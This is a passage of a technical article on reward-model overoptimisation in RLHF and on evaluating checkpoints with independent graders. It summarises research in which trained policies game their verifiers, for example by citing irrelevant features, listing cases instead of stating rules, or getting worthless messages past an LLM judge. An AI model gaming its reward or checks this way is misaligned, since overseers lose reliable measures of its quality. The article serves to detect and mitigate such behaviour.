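Methods such as DPO, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to their win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

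Some rewards stay accurate while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which a judge scored 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, and the experimenters checked each one against an answer key. Over all 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the policy never gained from fooling the judge. But the run was short, and judging whether an answer is correct is a narrower task than predicting what people will like.

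Four remedies are common:

| Remedy | What it changes | New labels | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Keeps the policy near the answers that the reward model learned from | None | Also limits what the policy can learn |
| Fresh comparisons and retraining | The reward model | Yes, in every round | Labelling work and repeated training |
| Reweighted comparisons | How much each old comparison counts | None | Few old answers resemble the new ones |
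| Relabelled rollouts | The rewards attached to stored answers | None beyond those for the new reward model | Inherits the new reward model's errors |

### Staying close to the old answers

A KL penalty doesn't improve the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

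In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note that the penalty slows training and that some recent teams have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Dropping it is riskier with a learned reward model or a language model as judge. They propose penalising the squared size of the policy gradient instead, which steers training towards regions where a small change in the policy barely changes the reward. They argue that a reward model's errors often form sharp peaks, for instance where a trivial change of format greatly raises the score.

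In the paper's RLHF experiments, this method had a higher win rate than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT. The theory behind it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which describes text poorly. The theory also doesn't rule out a broad region of answers that the reward model consistently overrates.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

Reward models have been retrained on new outputs since the modern form of RLHF began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots while people kept comparing short clips of their latest behaviour. When the reward model learned only from early clips of the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

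Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold reward is γd log k higher than after a single round covering d. In the example above, a policy at a KL of 148 would gain no gold reward with one frozen reward model but 6.8 with four successive ones. The prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good around its own starting policy as the first one was, and that the distances add up.

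Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the annotators, and a new proxy reward model learned from the labels. They varied three choices, mostly with eight random seeds per setting:

- **Comparisons.** Training the reward model on all rounds' data together worked best. Using only the latest data, or a mixed sample of the same size, was less effective.
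- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models did no better than using the latest one. Ensembles improved when the reward models grew from 70 to 160 million parameters, and came close to the result of combining all the data.
- **Starting policy.** Restarting from the initial policy in every round was the most reliable. Continuing from the last policy performed worst, because a policy that had overoptimised rarely recovered. Starting partway between the two gave steady improvement but could not rescue the worst runs.

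In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200. In later rounds, it stayed positive when the policy restarted from its initial weights. The gains flattened after three rounds, and slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Combining all the data gives the reward model newer answers and four times as many comparisons. The runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons clearly beat the first round, which used the same amount of data, so newer answers help by themselves. The further gain from combining everything may come mostly from quantity, especially as 1,000 comparisons is a very small dataset. These results also don't test the formula for k rounds, because a policy that restarts each round doesn't accumulate distance.

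Restarting may be unnecessary if the reward model changes often enough. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared three schedules with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. An offline version collected all its comparisons from the initial policy. A periodic version retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting weights after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the data so far. An online version updated both after every 64 comparisons and never restarted. Both versions that collected new answers beat the offline one.

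Earlier online methods had eventually collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal, which has the same form as the lowered baseline in AsymRE. Their best method also sampled 16 answers per prompt and requested a comparison of the two on which an ensemble of 100 small reward heads disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the offline version trained on 200,000.

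That tenfold saving comes from the whole method, including how it chooses questions. Christiano and colleagues had also chosen comparisons by disagreement, and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and judged the final win rates, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would save with human annotators. The thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

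### Updating the reward model without new human labels

Some methods refit the reward model during training to evidence they already have. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to tell human demonstrations from the policy's answers. When this reward model was frozen, the policy raised its reward by changing the length of its answers. Refitting the reward model to recent answers suppressed this shortcut. *Cooper* (2025) uses rule-based checks to identify correct answers, and updates the reward model with those answers as the policy trains. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a scorer that, at each iteration, recalibrates on examples with human feedback and then scores the rest of the data.

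These methods all use demonstrations, checkable answers or human feedback as an outside standard. By contrast, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes sorting the policy's new answers into good and bad by the reward model's own scores, then training the reward model on the result. This could make the reward model more consistent, but it can't reveal its confident errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

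Ackermann and colleagues (2025) tested preference labels derived from the policy's own answers, using their own version of an existing method. The policy wrote ten answers to each prompt, a program grouped them by meaning, and answers from the largest group were labelled better than the rest. On a summarisation task with three seeds, the method's win rate averaged 57.1%, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The method also trailed PPO in two of three single-seed comparisons.

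Another option is to leave the reward model alone and correct particular faults. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically read recent rollouts and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then applied the penalties to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, whereas adding the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model once on those habits.

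### Reweighting the old comparisons

If new labels are unavailable, importance sampling offers another way to refit the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues call their version off-policy corrected reward modelling. It weights each old comparison by

w = [π₂₀(y₊ | x) π₂₀(y₋ | x)] / [π₁(y₊ | x) π₁(y₋ | x)],

where y₊ is the answer that the annotator preferred and y₋ is the other one. This is the product of the two answers' importance ratios. The annotator's choice cancels, because people judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. In the length example, short pairs get a weight of 1/99 and long pairs a weight of 99, and the fit moves from 2.8 to −2.8 without a single new label.

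Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the weighted fit approaches the best fit for policy 20. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest weight, which can be very large. Each weight covers two answers, so the variance of its logarithm is about double that for one answer. In the earlier example of 1,000-token answers whose token probabilities had shifted by 2%, weighting two answers instead of one reduces the effective share of the data from 67% to 45%.

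Policies in RLHF move much further than that. At a KL of 40, a typical answer from policy 20 is about e⁴⁰ times as probable under policy 20 as under policy 1. A dataset of 278,496 pairs from policy 1, the size Ackermann and colleagues used, would contain practically no such answers, and reweighting can't add them.

In their language-model experiments, they therefore flattened the weights. They divided by a mixture of the two policies' probabilities, which limited each ratio to at most 10, and then raised the ratio to the power 0.001. The largest weight is then 10^0.001, or about 1.002, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less probable still has a weight of about 0.9. Retraining with these weights is almost the same as retraining on the original comparisons.

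The full method still outperformed PPO. Besides reweighting, it starts each round by moving the KL penalty's anchor to the latest policy and resetting the value function and optimiser. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three rounds averaged a 73.6% win rate over three seeds, against 62.9% for PPO. In single runs, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% with Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 64.9% to 79.8% with Pythia 6.9B. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points. The same 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, but a separate run with GPT-4.1 nano in both roles also favoured the method, by 70.4% to 57.0%.

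An ablation on the 1-billion-parameter model, with one seed, suggests where the gain comes from:

| Version | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with value function and optimiser reset | 60.0 |
| PPO with the KL anchor moved | 67.5 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7 |

Moving the anchor accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, with the original reward model still in place. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights, from retraining itself, from combining the moved anchor with the resets, or from chance. Results in the main experiment had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points between seeds. In another set of single runs, changing the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 moved the win rate between 70.0% and 74.4% with no trend. The experiments lack an obvious control, the full method with every weight set to 1.

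Moving the anchor also loosens the penalty. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, m rounds with penalty strength β have the same effect as one round with strength β/m, because both multiply the initial policy's probabilities by e^(mr/β). The PPO baseline used β = 0.05, although 0.03 gave a higher gold score in a later check. Tuning β did not close the gap to the full method, so a looser penalty may not fully explain the gap.

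Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested anchor resets without reweighting. The resets led to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate, and improved RLHF performance on the same summarisation task. This makes it still more likely that moving the anchor caused most of the improvement reported in 2025. A team could try resets first, since they require neither importance weights nor another reward model.

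### Relabelling stored rollouts

A new reward model creates a further problem for any system that stores rollouts, because their rewards still come from the old one. Suppose a buffer holds four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Old score | Old advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
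| 4 | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.6 | +0.15 |

The mean score is 0.50 under the old reward model and 0.45 under the new one. Training on the stored scores makes answer 1 more likely and answer 4 less likely, but under the new scores both updates should go the other way. Importance ratios can't correct this because they are never negative, so they can't change the sign of an update. Answer 2's score hasn't changed, but its advantage must still be recomputed because the mean has changed.

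*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved the problem for simulated robots by rescoring the whole buffer every time the reward model changed. Christiano and colleagues had chosen policy-gradient methods partly because these cope better with a changing reward, but such methods make little use of old data. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that learns from stored experience but is fragile when the reward changes. Rescoring significantly improved performance over ten runs on a task in which a four-legged robot learned to walk. With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, the complete method matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks.

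PEBBLE didn't involve language models, but the arithmetic of the four answers also applies to them. Relabelling matters more when a system stores more data. If the queue holds only one batch, the team can discard it when the reward model changes. Rescoring a replay buffer or a large offline dataset requires running the reward model again, but not generating new responses. To rescore agent rollouts, the system must also have saved whatever the scorer inspects, such as the final state of the files.

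All the answers in a group need scores from the same version of the reward model. Only score differences matter, so a new version may score everything 1 point higher without changing any comparison. If only answer 4 were rescored, and its new score were 1.6, its advantage would be +0.75, five times the correct value.

Stored rollouts are another reason to keep old comparisons when retraining the reward model. A reward model trained only on the latest policy's answers has to extrapolate when it scores stored answers from earlier policies.

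### What else to reset

Several other parts of the system depend on the old reward and need attention when the reward model changes:

- **Value function.** PPO's critic predicts returns under the old reward, so its advantages are wrong until it has relearned. Ackermann and colleagues reset it and found that its error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 samples. Runs that changed the reward model every 10,000 samples did much worse than runs that changed it every 100,000, and they suspect the critic. A team could train the critic on relabelled rollouts before updating the policy again. GRPO has no critic, so it should tolerate more frequent changes.
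- **Optimiser state.** Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. With a common setting of 0.999, the average of the squares still has 37% of its weight on gradients from the old reward after 1,000 updates. If the new reward produces larger gradients, the first steps will be too large. Ackermann and colleagues reset this state too.
- **Stored quantities derived from rewards.** Advantages, group means, running reward statistics and OAPL's estimate of V* all need recalculating from the new scores.
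- **KL anchor.** The anchor should be a policy whose answers the reward model can score reliably. After training on fresh comparisons, that can be the latest policy. If the new model learned only from old answers, moving the anchor gives the policy more freedom without a matching improvement in the reward.
- **Monitoring.** The reward curve will jump when the model changes, so a few saved checkpoints need rescoring to fill in the policy–reward grid. Any threshold for stopping or for choosing a checkpoint also needs setting again on the new scale.

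## Judging the result with a grader the policy was not trained on

A policy's high training score doesn't prove that training worked, even if the reward model is up to date. Every update is based on that score, and teams often use it to pick the final checkpoint. Both uses favour policies whose scores are too high for their quality. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the wider problem objective mismatch. Fitting the reward model, training the policy and evaluating the result have different objectives, and progress on one may not carry over to the next. Reward models typically predict only 60–75% of held-out human choices, so a policy can raise its score considerably without giving better answers.

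Two errors inflate the training score. Selection error comes from choosing a checkpoint that scored highest partly by luck, and scoring that checkpoint again on new questions removes it. Exploitation occurs when the policy produces answers that the grader wrongly rewards. Detecting it requires a grader that makes different mistakes.

### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

Suppose a team compares 20 equally good checkpoints using an evaluation whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, about what 625 questions give at 50% accuracy. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint appears about 0.037 better than it is. If the team scores that checkpoint again on new questions, even with the same grader, the new error is independent of the choice and averages zero.

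Real checkpoints also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If true quality varies between K candidates with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation e, the score of the best-looking candidate is too high by an average of

κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With 20 checkpoints and s = e = 0.02, the winner appears 0.053 better than the average checkpoint, and half of that lead is real. Only noise that differs between checkpoints matters here. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score and doesn't affect the choice.

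A rule that keeps a new checkpoint whenever it scores higher can also make the model worse. If the new checkpoint is actually 0.02 worse and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.02, it will still score higher 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear about 0.01 better on average.

Reusing the same questions for many decisions lets the error build up. Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored higher. With 16 reused questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. These loops changed prompts rather than weights, but choosing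 between checkpoints has the same statistical problem.

In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) first chose checkpoints of a search agent trained with reinforcement learning by testing them on about 36 questions per dataset. The chosen checkpoint scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another, but 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions from each. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500, so the small test could not distinguish neighbouring checkpoints.

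Public leaderboards have the same bias, because the top entry is the best of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this bias by resampling. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they drew 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranked the 173 models on them, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average down to match the lower noise of the full set. They estimated that the top score of 79.2%, shared by two models, was overstated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

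*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that winners' scores are consistently too high on reused benchmark questions. It also notes that a standard confidence interval doesn't correct this bias, because the interval is still centred on the biased score.

### Answers that the grader wrongly rewards

Testing the policy on new questions can't reveal that it exploits the training reward if that same reward grades the answers. In the earlier example with three answers, a million new answers from the new policy would still average 0.64 under the training reward, but only 0.34 under the better reward.

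*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, selects checkpoints using questions that don't appear in training, but scores them with the judge that supplied the training reward. Using new questions prevents a checkpoint from being selected because it memorised the training questions. A checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge would still score well, so the paper's results on outside benchmarks are better evidence.

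A team can measure both errors by scoring the starting model and the chosen checkpoint in three ways:

| | Starting model | Chosen checkpoint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grader, questions used to choose the checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Training grader, new questions | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Reference grader, same answers to the new questions | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

In these invented figures, selection accounts for 0.04 of the apparent gain. Another 0.12 disappears when the grader changes, and that part is exploitation if the reference grader is right. The calculation has to use gains rather than raw scores, because the reference grader also gives the starting model a lower score, and training can't have caused that difference. The change of −0.12 is the interaction term from the policy–reward grid.

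If the reference grader uses a narrower range of scores, the same improvement will produce a smaller gain. If that seems possible, the team can use the reference grader to pick the better of two answers and compare win rates.

### One policy, a weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a trained model exploits its grader on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. Three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and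 Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that took no part in training.

On the starting model's medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. These figures describe the verifiers only on answers from before training. As training went on, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and counted how many all three panel members rejected:

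| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier, start to end of training | 39% to 65% | 63% to 75% |
| Strong verifier, range during training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

This rate can rise even if exploitation doesn't, because genuine improvements become rarer as training goes on, so the verifier's random errors make up a larger share of the new credits. The results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, are more convincing. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost 25% of its gain over the starting model. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

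The weak verifier's score did not reveal the exploitation, since it peaked at or near the final checkpoint. A team that chose by that score would have picked one of the worst late checkpoints. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact steps may differ in another run, but policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in exploitation.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning signal that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and compared the policy's average log-probability per token for those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the signal tracked the panel's score with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. It could be checked between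 full evaluations with little extra work.

### An exact checker watching flawed ones

The panel is fallible, so the rubric experiment can't show exactly how much a bad verifier lowers quality. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the true score can be computed. An access-control policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can determine exactly which features caused each decision.

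In each run, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with one of several flawed checkers. The exact checker also scored every rollout, but its scores did not influence training. The table shows one run for each flawed checker. The starting model scored 0.731 on the exact checker.

| Checker used in training | What is wrong with it | Its own score at the end of training | Exact score on held-out cases |
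|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision, not the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Language-model judge | Makes occasional reading errors | 1.000 | 0.865 |

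The two score columns come from different cases, so even the exact checker's row shows a gap. But the flawed checkers' own scores barely indicate which runs went well. Four of these checkers gave perfect scores to policies whose exact scores ranged from 0.667 to 0.865. The outdated checker gave 0.619 to a policy that did as well as the policies trained with the exact checker, which scored 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs.

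The model learned to cite more and more features when trained with the sufficiency and recall checkers, since neither penalised irrelevant ones. With the outcome checker, nearly every answer stated the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were equal and 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal.

Whether a checker ranked answers correctly mattered most. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The sufficiency checker did so 21% of the time, and the outcome checker did no better than chance. The outdated checker's scores were at the wrong level but mostly in the right order, and GRPO's advantages depend almost entirely on that order. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored too generously did more harm than those that scored too harshly.

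A second implementation reproduced the direction of these results but not their size. In the original setup, runs trained with the sufficiency checker scored 0.218 lower than runs trained with the exact checker. They also scored lower in all ten replications, but the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and in three replications it was within two standard errors of zero. Several pre-registered attempts to explain the difference between the two implementations failed. The experiments also used models of at most 4 billion parameters.

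### Which mistakes a policy will find

A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its safety in training, because a policy can exploit a single kind of mistake if it produces the answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which mistake a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a given kind of bad answer by how often the verifier accepts it. With 256 answers per update, a kind that makes up 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 3 undeserved rewards per update. A kind that makes up 0.5% and is accepted 80% of the time earns about 1. The policy should learn to exploit the first kind sooner, even though the verifier accepts it less often.

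Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind of answer with the highest product spread first. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted which kind would spread first in only 6. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. No policy exploited a judge on easy problems. On hard ones, a bad answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, which gives it a large advantage.

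Lyu and colleagues deliberately taught the starting policies to produce some bad answers. Without this, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. Their score also predicts only the first mistake that a policy exploits, and in several runs the policy later exploited another. An audit of samples from the actual starting policy is therefore worth doing before training, but it can't replace checks during and after training.

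### Mistakes that two graders share

A reference grader reveals only the training grader's mistakes that it doesn't also make. If both graders overrate a kind of answer by the same amount, training can lead the policy to produce many more such answers, and the two scores will rise together.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

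σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.7, averaging three judges reduces the variance by only 20%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 30%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise finds that repeated votes add little when the judges' errors are correlated. Asking the same model several times mostly averages out its random variation and does not remove its systematic preferences.

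In the rubric experiment, the verifiers and the panel may share mistakes. The weak verifier awarded about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the two made each kind of mistake in almost the same proportions. For example, both often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that such failures are inherent in checking rubrics with language models, and say they can't rule out failures common to the verifiers and the panel.

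The rubrics themselves did have a flaw. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. When the three-model panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong verifier over the starting model on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

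HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to things that should be present, so the rise in its score is weaker evidence of better answers than it appears. An outside benchmark can share a training reward's blind spot even if different people wrote it. The judgements without a rubric also come from language models, which is a weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that comparison doesn't cover overall preferences.

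### Why scores from different grader versions don't mix

A new grader can score the same answers differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes changes in the scale's zero point, the weighting of criteria and the resolution (how finely the scores separate answers). If only the zero point moved, a team could rescore some old answers with the new grader and subtract the difference, but this doesn't correct the other two changes.

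Suppose a grader combines accuracy and brevity, and an update raises the weight of accuracy from 50% to 80%:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Score from version 1 | Score from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

A team that scored model A before the update and model B after it would compare 0.75 with 0.74 and conclude that they are equally good. But version 1 scores A 0.10 higher than B, and version 2 scores B 0.08 higher than A. Subtracting a constant can't reconcile the two versions, because they rank the models in opposite orders.

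Scores that no longer distinguish between answers are just as hard to repair. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports that after an update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the judge's scores were the same. A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues compared successive sizes of Qwen3 judges and successive releases of MiniMax judges, and found a robust improvement only from the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to the one with 4 billion.

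The version of a grader includes more than its weights. *Who Drifted* (2026), which covers how to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the system under test, counts a harsher scoring prompt as a change of judge even if the model stays the same. The questions and the program that extracts answers matter too. Verma evaluated one model twice, each time with 500 questions per dataset, and the averages were about 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma lists several possible causes, including different questions, a different method of extracting answers and a different state of the search tool, but has not yet identified the right one. The same training variant ranked first both times despite the change in absolute scores.

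### Where programs are exact and where they only approximate the goal

A team that scores answers with a program instead of a learned judge doesn't need a reference grader if the program checks exactly what the team wants. A proof checker checks exactly whether a proof establishes the stated theorem, and comparing a final number with a correct answer key checks exactly whether the number is right. In both cases, there is no wrongly rewarded answer for the policy to find, but the chosen checkpoint still needs to be tested on new problems because selection error remains.

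Many programs check something narrower than the goal. For example, a test suite runs code on a limited set of inputs, and Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit in which the tests for 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted an incorrect patch. Their own outcome checker always graded the decision correctly, and failed only because the goal was a correct explanation, which it did not check.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a gap develops in training. The model is given descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must find the rule behind the labels. The ordinary verifier checks only whether the proposed rule reproduces the labels, so a model can also pass by listing the trains by name. A stricter verifier renames the trains before checking, so a list fails but a real rule still passes.

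Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the strict verifier, and scored each copy with both. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Longer training may also lead larger models to use the shortcut. Olmo 3 32B used it on none of 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used it on 13.

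Some verifiers combine a program with a language model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check an agent's actions in simulated phone apps. Identifiers must match exactly, and a language model judges free text such as the body of an email. On 450 runs that people had labelled, this verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model alone. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were correct, compared with 53% of those the language model alone accepted. But when Froger and colleagues used a first version as a training reward, the agent learned to get worthless messages past the language-model part. An additional check stopped this. The labelled runs came from agents built on various existing models, so the 99% doesn't show how well the verifier would judge a policy trained with it as the reward.

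### A procedure for evaluating checkpoints

1. Choose a reference grader before training starts and keep it out of the reward, the data filtering and the tuning of prompts. A model from another developer is a minimum. A grader that uses other evidence, for example by running the code or looking up the facts, is less likely to share the training grader's mistakes. At least one evaluation should also use different criteria, such as overall preference without the rubric.

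2. Sample new answers from the starting model and from every checkpoint under comparison, on prompts outside the training set and with the settings that users will get. Stored training rollouts are a poor substitute, because older weights wrote them and reweighting them can leave a very small effective sample.

3. Use one set of questions to choose a checkpoint and another to report its score. The size of the first set should depend on the difference that matters. With 500 questions, a gap of 2 points between two checkpoints is usually within the noise.

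4. Score everything with one version of the grader, and record its weights, its prompt and the program that reads its output. Keep the answers too. If the provider of a hosted model withdraws it, the team can then rescore the old answers with the replacement.

5. Read a sample by hand. Answers on which the two graders disagree show what the policy has exploited. The sample also needs random answers that both graders approved, since only these can reveal a shared mistake. If a problem affects 5% of them, 60 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one case. For agents, the whole rollout matters. Verma logged each search agent's queries, the documents it found and whether its answer relied on them. In one run the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and Verma argues that these logs would have exposed the problem.

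6. Retire a grader from final evaluation once it has guided many decisions. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints passes at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information from the grader to the model, which is very little next to thousands of updates on a reward. But a team that uses the same grader to choose learning rates, data and checkpoints for months gradually selects for its mistakes, and new questions won't undo that. The old grader can still serve for routine monitoring. Before switching, the team should score several stored checkpoints with both graders, as it would when replacing a reward model.

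## Estimating a new model's quality from labels on an older model's answers

The most trusted reference grader is often a group of people, who need time to label answers, so a team may have many human labels for an older model's answers and none for the new model's. Estimating the new model's quality from those labels is off-policy evaluation. The older model is the behaviour policy μ, the new model is the target policy π, and the team wants to estimate J(π, r′), the new model's average score under the trusted reward r′.

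These methods reweight the old policy's outcomes, predict the new policy's outcomes, or combine the two approaches. Researchers developed them for decisions that are risky to try out. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) mentions robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy, where running a new policy can be expensive, dangerous or unethical.

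### Reweighting the old labels

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, applied importance sampling to this problem. Suppose n old answers have trusted labels r′ᵢ, and wᵢ is each answer's importance ratio π/μ. The ordinary estimate is

(1/n) Σ wᵢ r′ᵢ,

and the weighted estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead:

Σ wᵢ r′ᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The ordinary estimate is unbiased, while the weighted one is biased in small samples but approaches the right value as the data grow. Precup and colleagues note that the weighted estimate is often more stable in practice, because a huge weight enters the denominator as well as the numerator. It also always lies between the lowest and highest labels in the data, while the ordinary estimate can fall outside the range of possible labels.

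Both estimates require the behaviour policy to give every action a non-zero probability. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary technically meets this condition, but a thousand labelled answers may still include none that the new model is likely to give.

Precup and colleagues also derived a per-decision version, which weights each reward only by the ratios of the actions that led up to it. This reduces the noise when rewards arrive throughout an episode. It doesn't help if the only score comes at the end of an answer, because every token precedes that score. In that case, the weights become as noisy for long answers as they do in training.

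### Predicting the new labels

The direct method fits a model of the reward to old data and applies it to the new policy's actions. With N new answers ỹⱼ, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ r(ỹⱼ).

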